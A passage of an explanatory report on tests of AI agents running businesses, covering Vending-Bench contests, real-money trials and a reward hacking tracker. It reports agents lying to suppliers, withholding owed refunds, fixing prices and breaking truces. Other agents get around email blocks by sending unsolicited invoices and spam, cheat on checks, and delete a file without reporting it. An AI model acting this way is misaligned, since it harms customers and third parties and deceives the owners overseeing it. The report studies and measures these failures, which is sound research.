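An agent can stay solvent by cheating customers or by doing almost nothing, and its owner might consider either a failure. The fall in bankruptcies from older to newer models could therefore mean that bad runs have become rarer, or that they now fail in ways other than bankruptcy.

### Collusion, lies and unpaid refunds

Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit in all its runs on Vending-Bench 2. But according to Inc., Andon Labs reported that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". It fixed prices with competitors, exploited a desperate one, and lied to suppliers and customers.

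According to the website Claude World, the agent told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that firm alone, and got a 40 per cent price cut. In fact it had bought from other firms too, and it placed only one more order with this one. In its review of the year, it listed withholding refunds among its successes, because this had saved hundreds of dollars. It also organised a price-fixing cartel of all four agents in Vending-Bench Arena, the contest version of the test.

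In his talk, Petersson showed the agent's reasoning about a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer. The agent considered claiming the payment was on its way, rejected this as dishonest, decided to pay, and then changed its mind because "every dollar matters". Unlike the agent that wrote to the FBI, this one understood its situation and knew what it owed, so a better memory or clearer error messages would not have helped the customer.

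Later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs found similar misconduct in Opus 4.7 but only price-fixing, and less of it, in Opus 4.8. Supplier deception returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model invented a cheaper quote from a competing distributor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (the exact 95 per cent interval is 43 to 95 per cent).

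Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but this is weak evidence that honesty lowers earnings in this test, because much of Opus 4.8's trouble came from mismanagement. And GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in an Arena contest in April 2026 with "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That description comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

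### The contest of July 2026

In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete against one another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026), making it the cheapest seller on the street.

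TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products between sellers.

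These totals do not give the share of runs with misconduct. Eleven broken truces could come from one run or be spread across all of them. The total also depends on how many truces an agent agreed to in the first place.

Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, or about $1.40 and $109 per run. If Opus 5 owed roughly as much as Sol, withholding the money raised its final balance by only about 1.5 per cent, which is too little to detect from the balance and was not enough to win. In one run, the agent reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.6 in one way, by ignoring requests without falsely promising to pay.

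The set-up probably encouraged some of this. Andon Labs told each agent to make more money than the others. Agents could report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. The agents may also have suspected that nobody could get hurt. Petersson quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The contest therefore shows what these models do when misconduct has no consequences, and they may treat real customers differently.

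### Fifteen businesses with real money

Trials with real money remove that doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models invented businesses and ran them on the open internet. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model started five businesses on 30 November 2026, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents had no human help, had to deliver within 24 hours and give refunds easily, and were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales.

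All 15 businesses lost money. The averages and medians here come from the individual results that Andon Labs published.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest loss | Median loss | Largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 | $64 | $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 | $134 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 | $273 | $311 | 1 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its losses. An agent that spent nothing would have finished with more money than any of the fifteen businesses.

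It is hard to judge after 77 hours whether Astra was idle or prudent. Saving money is sensible when nobody wants the product, and an owner might prefer to lose $89 rather than $203. But Claude's 11 sales are evidence about what people will buy, which could be worth more than the $114 difference if the business continued. In the simulators, inactivity eventually hurts the agent through a daily fee or a cash shortage it has to plan for, whereas a three-day trial ends before inactivity has cost anything.

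The models' ranking also depends on whether we compare typical or worst results. Claude lost less than Gemini on average, but its printer of funeral programmes lost $503, more than any other business. Claude's other four businesses lost between $95 and $177. Gemini's results were consistently poor. Astra's were uneven like Claude's, with one business responsible for more than half its total loss.

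Five businesses per model are enough to show that Astra lost less than Gemini. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only 1.6 per cent of the time, according to a rank test. The figure for Astra and Claude is about 10 per cent, so that gap could be chance.

No business used up its $1,000, so none became insolvent, but together they operated for only about 48 days. If the risk were constant over time, that record would be consistent with an 85 per cent chance of insolvency within a month. The trial is too short to test the coherence that Vending-Bench was built to measure.

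### Invoices, spam and sleep

Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents, set fewer rules in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave seven models a computer, an email address, a payment account and $300 each, and told them to make as much money as possible. Over the 72-hour trial, the agents sent a total of 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself.

Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems and emailed the projects' owners free reports. When its email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it turned to Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices to customers, as another way to reach people. It sent 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each, a total of $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and it had not done. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales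 action.

Grok 4.5 also used invoices to get around an email limit, for a total of $81. Before that, it had collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from a public forum and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three such emails a day.

Each agent correctly identified an obstacle, without the kind of confusion seen in the 2025 agents, and got around it in a way that harmed the people who received the invoices and emails. The final balances do not show this. The seven agents together lost only $360 of their $2,100, about $51 each. If one stranger had paid a $599 invoice, Qwen would have ranked first as the only agent to make a profit.

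Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs and cancelled every invoice after recipients complained. In an unsupervised deployment, nobody would have been monitoring the inbox for such complaints.

Almost all of the agents had the opposite problem, choosing to sleep (pause until a set time) for most of the 72 hours. Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping costs little and reduces the computing bill. The seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing, eight times what they lost from their accounts. If the owner pays that bill separately, the account balance leaves out most of the cost of the business.

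The trial ran each model only once, so it can't measure how often any of these models misbehaves. An earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, was no better controlled. The agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours, lied, sent spam and gained five users. The reported loss was $447, although the agent's own money fell by only $99.50.

### Months with real customers

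Andon Labs has run longer trials with real businesses, though with people on hand. In 2025 its vending machine agents made no meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by staff, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm and lost about $6,000 in two months, before fixed costs. It ordered too much food and was easy to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99 per cent discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply it.

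GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but Petersson cautions against comparing the two. Gemini had run the café during the unusual publicity of its launch, and conditions were calmer under GPT-5.5.

Three successive Claude models ran a shop in San Francisco from March to June. The shop took in $17,194 in revenue, while the models' tokens cost $15,744, before rent, stock or wages. The business was failing, but it was still making sales after more than three months. Together with the café, it suggests that 2026 models can keep a real business open for months while managing it badly. Two businesses are too few to show how often such models would fail to keep one open.

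Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem", because real events happen once and simulated ones may not be believable. He proposes copying a real situation into a simulation and repeating it from there. After a Gemini agent running a radio station played a Nazi army marching song that a listener had requested, Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused, which puts their rate of playing it below 11 per cent. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often models fail when their email account is blocked, as Qwen's was.

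### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to provide rates for many models on the same tasks. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated by passing a task's checks without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, five times each. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

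| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The clearest improvement between versions is from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which cheated far less. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is wide, at 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but Opus 5's rate is well above it, so the improvement is probably real. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though part of that gap may be because Flash is a smaller model. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 on Vending-Bench 2, so an owner who looked only at balances would not have seen that the newer version was probably safer to leave unsupervised.

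Even a low cheating rate adds up over a long job. If tasks were independent, an agent with a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each one would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1 per cent per task, the chance would be 98 per cent. Everyday work probably offers fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these figures may be too high. The average also doesn't show whether an agent's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios, which an owner could avoid.

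A falling rate doesn't guarantee less harm either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns, according to The Decoder, that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat equally often, because their methods may work better and be harder to detect. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, much as Opus 5 did with price-fixing.

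### What to record besides money

A report on collapses should count harm to others, rule-breaking, idleness and recovery separately. If they were combined with profit in one score, a profitable year could hide a serious offence. Rabanser and colleagues gave this reason for leaving safety out of their average.

Testers should report how many people or firms an agent harmed and how badly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* grades harm on four levels: no real damage, recoverable loss, real cost to recover, and irreversible or critical harm. In its collection of 3,607 complaints about AI agents, 3.4 per cent reached the top level. Users chose what to post and a language model graded the posts, so the figure doesn't show how often agents cause such harm, but the scale would suit a business run. Testers should grade the harm twice, once as it happened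 and once as it would have been if nobody had stepped in. Qwen's invoices would get a low first grade and a higher second one.

Rule-breaking is harder to count because somebody has to recognise it. AISI uses a language model to read each run and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judges by building opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A business simulator could detect much of its agents' rule-breaking from its own records, by checking promised refunds against payments, quotes mentioned to suppliers against emails received, and agreed minimum prices against the prices on the machine. The report should also give the number of opportunities to break rules, such as refunds owed and truces made.

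Idleness can be measured by the longest period in which the agent did nothing useful although it had work to do, such as answering customers or refilling an empty machine with stock from the storeroom. This is better than counting hours asleep, because an agent waiting for a delivery may have nothing to do. The share of capital left unspent would help identify agents that avoid losses by hardly trading.

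The report should state how long it took to resume normal operation after the first mistake or offence, and who ended the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually worked out for itself that its goods had only been late, but a person had to stop Qwen. If the question is whether an agent can work unsupervised, a run that a person rescued should count as a failure.

All of this should be available for each run as well as in total. If readers could see the refunds owed and paid, and the truces made and broken, in each of Opus 5's six contest runs, they could tell whether its misconduct recurred across runs or was confined to one.
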